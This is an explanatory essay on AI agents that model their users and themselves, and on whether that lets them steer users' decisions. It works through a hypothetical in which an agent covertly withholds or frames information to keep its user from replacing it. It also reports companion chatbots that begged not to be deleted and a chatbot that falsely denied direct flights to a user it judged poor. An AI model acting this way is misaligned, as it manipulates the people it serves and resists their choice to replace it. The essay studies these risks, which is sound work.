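# AI agents that model their users and themselves: the risks to the user

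## User models, self-models and the argument that they endanger the user

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal for someone over many steps, using tools such as mail, files or payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Companies sell agents that sort mail, book travel, fill in forms and write software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, 24 of which came out or gained major new features in 2024 or 2025.

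An agent that works for one person for weeks builds a picture of what that person knows, wants and fears. It also has some picture of itself, such as which tools it has and what its job is. Researchers in AI safety, human-computer interaction and philosophy have begun to ask whether the two pictures together could let the agent influence the person's decisions in ways the person would not accept. The argument for this concern has several steps, and different authors use its terms differently.

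### Agents and chatbots

No definition of "agent" is generally accepted, as Casper, Bailey and colleagues noted in *The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition of the same survey. For the later edition, Staufer and colleagues included only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, cope with vague instructions, and change things in their surroundings "rather than merely conversing with users". In practice, the last requirement meant write access to a computer. Staufer and colleagues add that words like "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intention or consciousness. The same applies to saying that an agent "knows" something.

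In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) illustrate the difference between chatbots and agents with a trip to the cinema. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, so a question about films produced text and the user did the rest. An agent given the same request might check local screenings, read reviews, consider the user's past preferences for films and show times, and buy the ticket. Casper and colleagues observe that harm from a chatbot usually passes through a human who acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly.

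An agent's influence over a person's decision depends mostly on how much it controls the situation in which the person decides. An agent that searches forty flights and shows three has already made most of the choice. A chatbot can also leave things out of an answer, but an agent's user often never sees the material it selected from.

An agent can also influence its user by choosing when to act. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) argue in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* that an agent doing work nobody requested must judge whether to act, what to do, and when and how to do it. An agent's work can start with a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own periodic review. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, which is acting without supervision, from proactivity, which is deciding for oneself whether and when to act. Its test for a worthwhile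 interruption comes from Eric Horvitz, who proposed in 1999 that the expected benefit of acting be weighed against the disruption to the user and the benefit of leaving the user in control.

The system in *Deep Personalization* (2026), for example, instructs a language model to decide whether to step in "RIGHT NOW". The instructions include a memory of when and how the user wants help and a guess at what the user is doing. One user profile describes a person who likes to receive drafts for review and dislikes frequent notifications. In one case, the user is correcting two weeks of calendar entries one at a time, and the system judges that offering to correct them in bulk is worth the interruption.

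An agent can also act before anyone asks. Oh and colleagues distinguish three depths of intervention: the agent may prepare material without showing it, suggest something for review, or execute a change without further confirmation. In their example, an agent works out a flight rebooking overnight, gets the user's approval in the morning and then books. Many products also ask for approval at similar points, especially before payments. But Staufer and colleagues found six enterprise platforms whose agents, once deployed, often run on triggers such as a new email, with no human involved during the task. They also found two browser agents that do not let the user take part once a task has started.

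Finally, a person who has already decided may leave the agent to carry out the decision, and the agent then affects what happens. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested this with 360 participants. For some of them, the assistant had replaced the letter they needed with its own, which asked for a suspension although the instruction was to cancel. Of this group, 75.0% sent the assistant's letter. Many of the senders may have come to prefer suspension, but eleven still gave cancellation as their final intention, so the letter they sent contradicted what they said they wanted.

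### What the agent represents about the user and about itself

A user model is whatever a system holds about a particular user that changes how it treats that user. A barista who starts a regular customer's usual order when the customer walks in has one. An AI agent's user model can be a memory store, which is a set of written notes that the system saves and reads in later sessions. It can also be an internal user representation, which is unwritten information about the user in the network's activations, the numbers the network computes during a conversation.

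Oh and colleagues describe how a user model affects an agent's behaviour. At each step *t* the agent has a context *c*, which includes past exchanges, memory and outside observations. From this it builds a representation of the user and the surroundings, *z* = R(*c*). It then draws its next action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *z*, *c*), a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given *z* and *c*. The user's reaction becomes part of the context for step *t* + 1, so each attempt to help also yields evidence about how this person responds. Oh and colleagues want the representation to separate observed facts, such as an explicit permission, from inferred states, such as attention or confidence. Yang draws a related distinction between remembered facts and the expectations that connect them. A misguided user model can still change how the system behaves. In one of the user reports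 that Yang gathered, an assistant cited an earlier remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request.

A user model can be as simple as a shoe size, with nothing about the user's mind. Theory of mind is more demanding. It is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The term comes from *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (Premack and Woodruff, 1978). Premack and Woodruff called such a system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the system can be used to make predictions. One of their examples is the sentence "Paul knows that I don't like roses". Anyone who accepts it can predict that Paul won't buy the speaker roses. Planning theory of mind also uses the model to choose an action that will change what the person believes or does. For example, the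 speaker might praise this year's tulips in Paul's hearing so that he buys those instead.

In the experiment, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee called Sarah watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She was right on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with a box full of cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had grasped what the actor wanted, but they conceded that the experiment could not settle this. She might instead have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the next step, or picked what she would have done in the actor's place. They also set aside whether her inferences were accurate. Researchers who test language models for theory of mind have a similar problem, because a correct answer may reflect shallow patterns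 in the training text.

Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, points out that humans can use theory of mind to deceive and exploit others. Nguyen warns that better theory of mind in language models could enable more targeted deception of their users.

Premack and Woodruff's definition covers the mental states that an individual attributes to himself as well as those he attributes to others. An AI system's self-model is its representation of its own dispositions, situation and effect on others. A teacher who has noticed that her pupils copy any example she puts on the board has this kind of self-knowledge, and she can choose her examples accordingly. Chai and Railton connect the idea to a principle of control theory, that an effective regulator of a process needs a model of the process and of its own capacity to affect it. They think neural networks could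 acquire such self-models while still well short of full self-consciousness. They see a possible gain for safety, because a system could then assess which of its internal processes tend to lead to harm. But knowledge of its own effects would also help a system that was steering someone.

Self-presentation, as distinct from a self-model, is what a system tells or implies to the user about its own nature, feelings or motives, whether or not it is true. For example, a shop assistant on commission who tells customers that he gains nothing from what they buy knows his own situation but misdescribes it.

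### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion changes a person's view or choice by means the person can see and weigh. A friend who lays out the running costs of two cars is persuading. Manipulation works by means that bypass or exploit the person's judgement, usually covertly. A car dealer manipulates a customer if the dealer notices that she is embarrassed about money and then asks her, in front of her children, whether the cheaper model is all she can manage. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weak points.

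*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws the boundary in much the same place with different labels. It uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour, treats manipulation as a harmful subset of it, and calls the open kind "rational persuasion". It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options by force, and from nudging, which alters how the options are laid out. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as one special case of manipulation, so a manipulator need not say anything false.

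Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, because it attacks the person's ability to reason. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interest.

An example in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) shows why the label can be hard to apply. One agent nudges someone to stand up because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk. Another gives the identical nudge mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement, which may amount to exploitative manipulation, according to the paper. The nudges differ in whose purpose they serve, and a user cannot take that purpose into account without knowing it. By the paper's own account, current frameworks do not reliably distinguish such cases.

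Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when doing so makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. For example, a writing tutor might praise a weak essay because the student hopes for praise. The student still hands in the weak essay, even though her hopes shaped the tutor's answer, which seems like the reverse of manipulation. Sycophancy gives too much weight to what the user expresses now. Yang contrasts it with an opposite failure, "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant lets what it has concluded about the user from earlier exchanges override her current instruction.

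### Advice from an agent on its own replacement

Suppose a user asks an agent that reads her mail and calendar whether she should switch to a rival assistant. Her messages include several complaints about losing an afternoon to setting up a new phone, so the agent's model of her includes her dislike of set-up work. Its model of itself includes the fact that the rival would replace it.

A good adviser would mention the set-up work, because it is a real drawback and she minds it more than most people do. But a manipulative answer could mention it in the same words. The agent could describe every tedious step first and leave the rival's lower price for the last line, without saying anything false. It could wait to raise the matter again until a week when her calendar is full. If it had seen the rival's trial offer in her mail a month earlier, it could have left the offer out of her morning summary,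 and she might never have asked. Or if she wrote that she was probably too lazy to switch, the agent could warmly agree.

These answers are hard for her to tell from honest advice. She sees what the agent shows her, but not how the agent chose it or what an agent with no record of her dislikes would have shown her.

Users have described cruder versions of the same thing. Yang searched forums, app reviews and a Chinese social platform and kept 118 public reports. In some, companion chatbots begged not to be deleted or invoked shared experiences when the user wanted to end the relationship. Because Yang searched for such accounts, they don't show how common the behaviour is. Yang notes that commercial incentives to retain users may contribute to it.

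### The argument in five premises

The argument that agents with these two models endanger their users runs as follows.

1. Agents form accurate models of their users.
2. Agents can use such a model to choose actions that change what the user believes or decides.
3. A self-model adds to this power or gives the agent a motive to use it.
4. Something pushes the agent to use the power against the user's interest.
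5. People's decisions shift as a result, more than they would without the modelling.

If all five hold, the agent's models of the user and of itself let it influence her decisions in a way she would not accept if she understood it. In the switching case, the agent is right that she dislikes set-up work, and it can infer that dwelling on it will make her more likely to stay. Its model of itself includes the fact that her leaving would end its role. Its training, or its maker's interest in subscriptions, favours the answer that keeps her. She stays, although she would have left if the agent advising her had no model of her.

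All five premises are necessary because any one can be false while the others are true. An agent that wrongly believes she hates set-up work will emphasize a drawback that doesn't bother her. A music service may have an exact model of a listener's taste but no way to work out which sentence would change his mind about anything, so premise 2 is a separate claim. Without premise 3, the argument would be about user models alone and would apply equally to a well-targeted advertisement.

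Premise 4 distinguishes the dangerous agent from the useful one, because an agent that knew the user well and could sway her might use both abilities to give her excellent advice. The premise has the word "something" because the pressure need not come from the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers, who can shape an agent's behaviour through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.

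Premise 5 is separate because an attempt at influence can fail. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Asking users how they feel about the agent is also not enough to establish whether it influenced them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, reports that when an agent argues for a particular outcome, personalisation can alter people's decisions without changing how trustworthy or competent they think the agent is.

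The comparison at the end of premise 5 also matters. Suppose that 60 of 100 users stay with their agent after reading general advice, and 70 of 100 stay when the same agent tailors the advice to what it knows about them. The modelling then accounts for ten of the 70 decisions to stay, because the other 60 users would have stayed after reading the general advice.

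## How an agent comes to hold a model of its user

According to Premise 1, agents form accurate models of their users. Suppose a user asks her agent for a cheap hotel near a certain hospital on Tuesday night. The agent may save a note that she prefers cheap hotels and read it again months later, when she plans a holiday. Anyone who has her messages can give them to a language model and ask it to infer things she never mentioned, such as her age or income. And while the agent writes its answer, its network's activations may encode a guess that she is short of money, although the agent never writes this down.

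The agent's user model can therefore take three forms: a memory store, a set of attributes inferred from the user's text, and a representation of the user in the language model's activations. The user can often open and correct a memory store, but she can't do this with the activations. The three forms also fail in different ways.

### The memory store

OpenAI's ChatGPT builds its memory store during ordinary conversation. The language model can call a tool named "bio", which saves a short sentence about the user for later sessions. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT saves a detail when the user asks it to remember something, but may also do so unasked if the detail might be useful later.

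*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what real memory stores contain. Eighty regular users, nearly all of them in Europe or the United States, donated their ChatGPT histories for research. They obtained the histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Sixty-five of the 80 users had memory entries, 2,050 in all.

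Dash and colleagues checked who had initiated each entry by searching the user's preceding message for expressions such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained one, so they conclude that ChatGPT initiated the other 96% of entries on its own. A keyword search can miss requests worded differently, and the listed expressions are all English, whereas 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 96%, but ChatGPT would still have initiated most entries unless the search missed hundreds of requests.

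GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Dash and colleagues used to label the entries, found personal data, as defined by the GDPR, in 28% of them. About 7% of the entries contained data in categories the law specially protects, most often health data, and 35% of participants had some health information in their memory. OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The labels for personal data are fairly rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

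GPT-4o checked the entries for seven kinds of mental state, including desires, intentions, emotions and beliefs, and found at least one in 52% of them. Agreement on this psychological content was 93%. Of the entries with a mental state, 73% contained desires and 14% contained emotions. Much of this is probably mundane, because the category of desires includes preferences and everyday goals. But one entry recorded a fear of failure about major career decisions. Another noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and trouble reaching doctors. An agent with that note has evidence of how much its advice influences the user.

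Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what the user had written. They measured this by word overlap, the fraction of an entry's words that also occur in the user's messages and in earlier entries. The figure was 47% when they compared an entry only with the message that triggered it.

Word overlap is weak evidence that an entry is true. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." The guess is sensible, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend's party. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the user's full history, and it rated this one "weakly supported". Overall, it rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were too low because, in those cases, the user had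 uploaded a file that the judge could not see.

An entry can be fully supported by what a user wrote and still be wrong about the user, because people ask questions on behalf of relatives, write fiction and change their minds. Dash and colleagues compared the entries with what users had written, but did not ask the users whether the entries were true. Their results therefore show that ChatGPT records what users write fairly faithfully, which is not enough to establish premise 1.

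The user can read, correct and delete these entries, but a mistaken entry can affect every later session until she finds and corrects it. An outsider may also plant false entries, which is called memory poisoning. Even true entries can make an assistant more inclined to agree with her. Some agents also retain information about the user that their interface does not show. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes how someone could estimate this information from the agent's choices.

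Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that intervenes before ChatGPT saves an entry about the user. They adapted three open language models to predict what ChatGPT would save from a message. If the prediction contains something sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests another wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?", which requests the same help without saying who needs it.

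The rewording was tested on about 36 messages. When the tool ran on models with additional training, GPT-4o judged that 94% of the rewritten messages revealed less about the user, and human annotators found that the answers remained useful in 87% of cases. When the models worked from a few examples in the prompt, the figures were 100% and 91%. This was a small test on single messages, and an agent that works for someone for weeks may need to know that she is the one trying to quit. If she rewords every request, she also loses much of the benefit of an agent that remembers her.

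### Attributes inferred from text

A language model can also infer things a person never stated. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common.

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They first spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves and recording eight attributes where they could, including age, location, occupation and income. Each model then read a profile's comments and gave its three best guesses for each attribute. GPT-4's first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its three guesses matched in 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8%,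 and least accurate on income, at 62.5%. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 reached 51% and the largest 66%. The models tested date from 2023, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do.

The labels came from people who had read the same comments, and the writers never confirmed them. So the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. If a joke about being an old man misled both the reader and GPT-4, the test counted GPT-4's answer as correct. Staab and colleagues also kept only labels of which they were at least "quite certain", and they took the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. A person who writes mostly about chess openings would be harder to profile.

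One company normally holds a memory store, but anyone who has the text can make this kind of inference. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model can do it at about 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time of human labellers. Because a later reader can run the inference again, nobody has to record the conclusions, and the user has no list of them to inspect.

Removing the obvious details gives only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that masked places, names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text that never explicitly mentions a place. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the attributes that human labellers had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% on the hardest, because these depended on clues like regional slang that the tool did not recognise.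 Attribution Shield might have a similar weakness. It removes the statement that the user smokes cannabis, but her turns of phrase may still suggest where she grew up, and Dash and colleagues did not test for that.

An agent can also learn about its user by asking questions. To avoid experimenting on real people, Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 on both sides. One copy played a friendly chatbot that secretly tried to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. The other copy played the user and was told not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations based on 20 profiles, the chatbot's guesses were right 59.2% of the time. Real people may be more or less guarded than GPT-4's imitation of them. They would also talk to a personal agent for much longer, and it has ordinary reasons to ask where they live.

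Later research has extended such inferences to personality. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites work on inferring personality traits from conversations with chatbots, and other work showing that leaks of personal attributes accumulate over repeated interactions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tracks that accumulation in agents with a memory. After every five sessions, a language model reads all the saved summaries and chooses a value for each of 24 attributes, or answers "undetermined" if it has no basis for choosing. Without that option, the model would produce a complete profile even of a user who had revealed nothing.

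### The internal user representation

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta whose inner workings anyone can examine. At each layer, this network represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 5,120 numbers. Chen and colleagues read the lists with linear probes. A linear probe is a formula that estimates one property, such as whether the user went to college. It multiplies each number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

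p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Researchers fit the probe's weights on conversations for which they know the user's education, then test the probe on conversations they held back. If it does well, the activations contain information about the user's education in an easily accessible form, but the network doesn't necessarily use that information.

Chen and colleagues could not find real conversations with reliable information about the users, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. On the conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute.

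To test whether the network used its internal representation of the user, Chen and colleagues changed that representation. They trained a second set of probes for this purpose and shifted the activations in the direction of those probes' weights, for example towards "low socioeconomic status". For each attribute, they then asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it. GPT-4 compared the answers for contrasting users and matched them to the right attribute for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, LLaMa2Chat at first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. Setting the user's socioeconomic status to low in its internal representation made it falsely claim that there were no direct flights.

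They then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows users this representation beside the chat. It displays the probes' estimates of the four attributes, each with a confidence between 0 and 100%, and updates them as the conversation goes on. Users can also fix an attribute at a value they choose and have the chatbot answer again.

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Chen and colleagues compared TalkTuner's estimates of age, gender and education with the participants' own answers. After six turns, 78% of the estimates were correct. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

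Many participants used the controls to see what other people would be told. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an eight-day itinerary. Three participants found that the chatbot gave longer or more detailed answers when it classified them as male. Another participant, a woman, got better answers after setting her gender to male and said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile". Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses, but on average the group rated their wish to see the display at 6.11 out of 7.

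In a study by Chen and colleagues, a man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The probe had correctly read the chatbot's model of the user, even though that model was wrong. The researchers saw this several times. For someone who wants to know why an agent gives the advice it does, a probe that is accurate about the agent's model is more useful than one that is accurate about the user.

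The 2024 study covered a single model. A follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found user models of the same general kind in several chatbots whose weights are public. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested three newer open models and included more psychological attributes, such as emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. They treated the model's own multiple-choice answers about the user as correct because they wanted to identify its assumptions, true or not.

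Holmov and colleagues also found a problem with a common way of training probes, which is to insert an artificial cue about the user before an unrelated task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained this way scored 0.98 to 0.99 on further examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 there. This result does not apply directly to the probes of Chen and colleagues, who used whole role-played conversations instead of one-line cues, but those probes also did worse with real people than with imaginary ones.

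Holmov and colleagues could rewrite the representation as well as read it. In one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, their method changed 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute, but also 37% of its answers about other attributes. A user who corrects one assumption on a dashboard might therefore change several others without noticing. Changing the intent that the model ascribed to its user also changed how often it refused harmful requests.

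Holmov and colleagues averaged the representations over many conversations and obtained what they call a "default user". In all three models, this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, although the models were highly confident only about his good intentions. A woman who reveals little about herself may therefore get answers tailored to the default user. This might partly explain why Chen and colleagues found lower accuracy for women, but they studied a different model and the connection is speculative.

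Reading an internal user representation directly requires access to the model's activations, which a company can keep private. An ordinary user can only ask the chatbot, and Chen and colleagues point out that language models are very unreliable at explaining their own output. According to Holmov and colleagues, work by Transluce, an AI research laboratory, also suggests that leading models adjust their behaviour to who they infer the user is but rarely mention it.

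The evidence for premise 1 is therefore strong for some facts about a user and weak for others. Language models infer age, sex and location well, and they take reasonable notes on what people say they want. But to steer a particular person, an agent would benefit most from knowing her dispositions, such as whether she gives in when she is short of time. Dash, Staab, Chen, Holmov and their colleagues did not compare any estimate of a disposition with how the person later behaved. Nguyen mentions experiments in which probes recovered what characters in a story believed. But a story states or implies the right answer, whereas even a real user may not know how she reacts to a deadline.

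### Combining weak cues

An agent could still arrive at such an estimate from ordinary events. Suppose 20% of users give in under time pressure, meaning they accept an offer they would otherwise refuse. One possible cue is buying something minutes before a sale ends. Suppose 60% of the users who give in show this cue, and 20% of the others do. The cue is then three times as likely in a user who gives in as in one who doesn't.

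Among 1,000 users, 200 give in and 800 do not. The cue appears in 120 of the 200 and 160 of the 800, so 120 of the 280 users who show it give in, or 43%. Of the users who also show a second, independent cue of the same strength, 72 give in and 32 do not, which raises the probability to 69%. A third such cue raises it to 87%.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same result more quickly. It multiplies the odds before each cue by how many times more likely the cue is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the odds start at 1 to 4. Three cues multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so they become 27 to 4, which is a probability of 27/31, or about 87%. No single cue was close to conclusive, but together they make the agent fairly confident.

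The calculation assumes that the cues are independent, which means that among people who give in, and likewise among people who don't, one cue makes the others no more likely. This often fails. Imagine that the agent finds a late purchase, an email to the shop about the purchase, and a message to a friend complaining that the sale had rushed her. All three come from a single afternoon. If the purchase made the two messages certain to follow, they add nothing, and the right probability is still 43%. Partial overlap gives something in between, as when each later cue is only 1.5 times as likely if she gives in:

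| Cues seen | Independent cues | Later cues partly overlap | All cues from one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 63% | 43% |

An agent that treats the three traces of one afternoon as independent evidence will be 87% sure of something it should consider slightly less likely than not.

A memory store can produce this mistake by itself. After the first cue, the agent might save "User gives in under time pressure." In the next session it reads the note, interprets an ambiguous message in that light and saves a similar note. Both notes now look like evidence, although the second came partly from the first. Dash and colleagues did not test for such a loop, but they suspect that ChatGPT's earlier entries influence its later ones, because the word overlap rises when they include memories from past conversations in the comparison.

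The store may also omit occasions when the user showed no cue. Suppose she faced six deadlines, hurried at three and took her time at the other three. By the figures above, 40% of people who give in would show no cue on a given occasion, against 80% of people who don't, so each calm decision halves the odds that she is someone who gives in. Three cues and three calm decisions put those odds at 27 to 32, a probability of 46%. An agent that saved only the hurried purchases would still estimate 87%.

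### Keeping the guesses explicit

In *Mind Modeling* (2026), Gena, a computer scientist at the University of Turin, proposes that systems state their guesses about a user's mind openly and keep revising them. Gena objects that most user modelling infers a fixed trait or preference directly from behaviour. Gena argues that the system should treat behaviour as evidence for several competing hypotheses about what the person believes, wants or feels, each with its own degree of confidence.

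Gena gives the example of a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. During a routine check-in, the person hesitates a little and says nothing about the medicine. A conventional system might record "low adherence", meaning that the person tends not to take medicine as prescribed. Gena's robot would consider three possibilities: the person believes they have already taken the medicine, is unsure or has forgotten, or is avoiding the subject. It would then say that it might be mistaken, ask whether the person has taken the medicine today, and use the answer to update its confidence in each possibility.

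In Gena's notation, the system turns an observation *o* into evidence *E* and updates its model of the user's mind:

m_{t+1} = U(m_t, E_t, s_t)

Here *m* is the set of hypotheses with their degrees of confidence, *s* is the system's own internal state, and *U* is the rule for updating. The system then chooses an action from *m*, *s* and the context. Bayes' rule could serve as *U*, but Gena does not prescribe a method. The proposal is untested, although an implementation is under way.

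Explicit hypotheses would help with the errors in the shopping example. If the agent recorded that all three cues came from one afternoon, it could count them as one piece of evidence. The user could also see the hypothesis that she gave in under pressure and tell the agent about the deadlines she had ignored. But the benefit depends on whether the agent acts on the hypotheses it displays. An agent built on a language model could show a hedged list while its activations encoded something else, as in the case of the man who was offered dresses.

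An inaccurate model of a user can harm her, even though it may make the agent worse at manipulating her. If a robot wrongly concludes that a person has forgotten her medication, its reminder may lead her to take a second dose. If it wrongly concludes that she is avoiding the subject, it may nag her when she has done nothing wrong. Some kinds of influence also don't depend on the model's accuracy. If a chatbot guesses a traveller's income and, based on that guess, tells her there are no direct flights to Hawaii, she will probably book a connecting flight even if the guess was wrong.

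Gena acknowledges the risks of over-interpretation, invasion of privacy and unwarranted confidence, and notes that a system acting on uncertain hypotheses may influence the user's behaviour. She proposes that the system represent uncertainty explicitly, update cautiously, and let users see and contest what it has inferred. However, contesting an inference can reveal more about the user. For example, a user who wants to correct the agent's belief that she gives in under pressure has to explain how she does make decisions, which gives the agent a more accurate model of her than before.

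## Predicting a mind and planning to change it

According to premise 2, an agent can use its model of a user to change what she believes or decides. In the switching example, it would have to predict how she would react to several possible answers, then pick the one most likely to keep her from switching. Most research on this ability in language models has tested only the prediction, by giving a model a short story and asking what a character believes.

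### Stories about false beliefs

In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Someone who answers "the box" has said where the marble is and ignored what Sally believes. The psychologists Wimmer and Perner published a test of this kind for children in 1983.

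Now suppose Sally watches through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble, without Anne noticing. Sally will look in the box, but Anne thinks Sally will look in the basket. Anne has a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's belief, and each further "thinks that" adds an order. Covert influence often depends on second-order beliefs. An agent that dwells on the set-up work will influence its user more if she thinks it is impartial, so it would benefit from knowing what she thinks about its motives.

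*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute of several years over what language models' answers to such questions show. Early studies found that language models did well on false-belief stories, and Kosinski argued that theory of mind can emerge just from learning which words go together. But Ullman (2023) and Shapira and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy dropped sharply when the stories were changed slightly. For example, if the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she returns, and a model that still answers "the basket" is probably following the familiar story. Strachan and colleagues then tested models on a large and varied set of tasks, and Street and colleagues tested them on harder questions about beliefs about beliefs.

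Evidence from more recent models is still inconclusive. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with four models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on one set of questions, ToMBench, and worse on another, ToMATO, which uses conversations between role-playing agents. Results were mixed on HiToM, whose questions go up to the fourth order and whose stories include characters who deceive each other. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on HiToM, at 74.7%, but its accuracy fell from 83.8% at its lowest setting for reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

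Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms performance on complex questions about minds, but a length limit may explain some of the errors. Where the settings allowed it, they limited answers to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 8,000 characters of English. The wrong answers of one model, DeepSeek-R1, clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, so some of them may have been cut off. The limit doesn't as easily explain why DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model did much better on HiToM without the multiple-choice options. Apparently they had been looking for the most plausible option instead of working out who believed what.

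All nine models came out in 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better, though progress in other skills doesn't guarantee it. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) examined a series of open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI and found that they had become better at reading comprehension without improving comparably at theory of mind. They also warn that success with stories may not carry over to conversation, because a story supplies facts about the characters that someone in a conversation may not have.

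### Choosing what to tell someone

A reader can correctly predict where Sally will look by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering what she believes or wants. Even a reader who considers her beliefs and wants is only predicting what she will do. Planning theory of mind also requires working out which action would lead her to look somewhere else.

To test this ability, Moore and colleagues designed a game called MindGames. A persuader, either a person or a language model, tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader can't lie, so it has to win by choosing which facts to disclose.

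The target is a simple program with assigned likes and dislikes. It adds up the effects it has information about, picks the proposal with the highest total, and keeps its earlier choice if there is a tie. It answers truthfully when the persuader asks about its information or preferences, but it never volunteers either.

Suppose the target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety. At the start, the only relevant fact it knows is that proposal C would raise public trust. The persuader wants it to choose A.

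| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also: C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also: B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to disclose two of the missing facts and withhold the other two. Praising A isn't enough, and a persuader that discloses everything loses because B is the target's best option.

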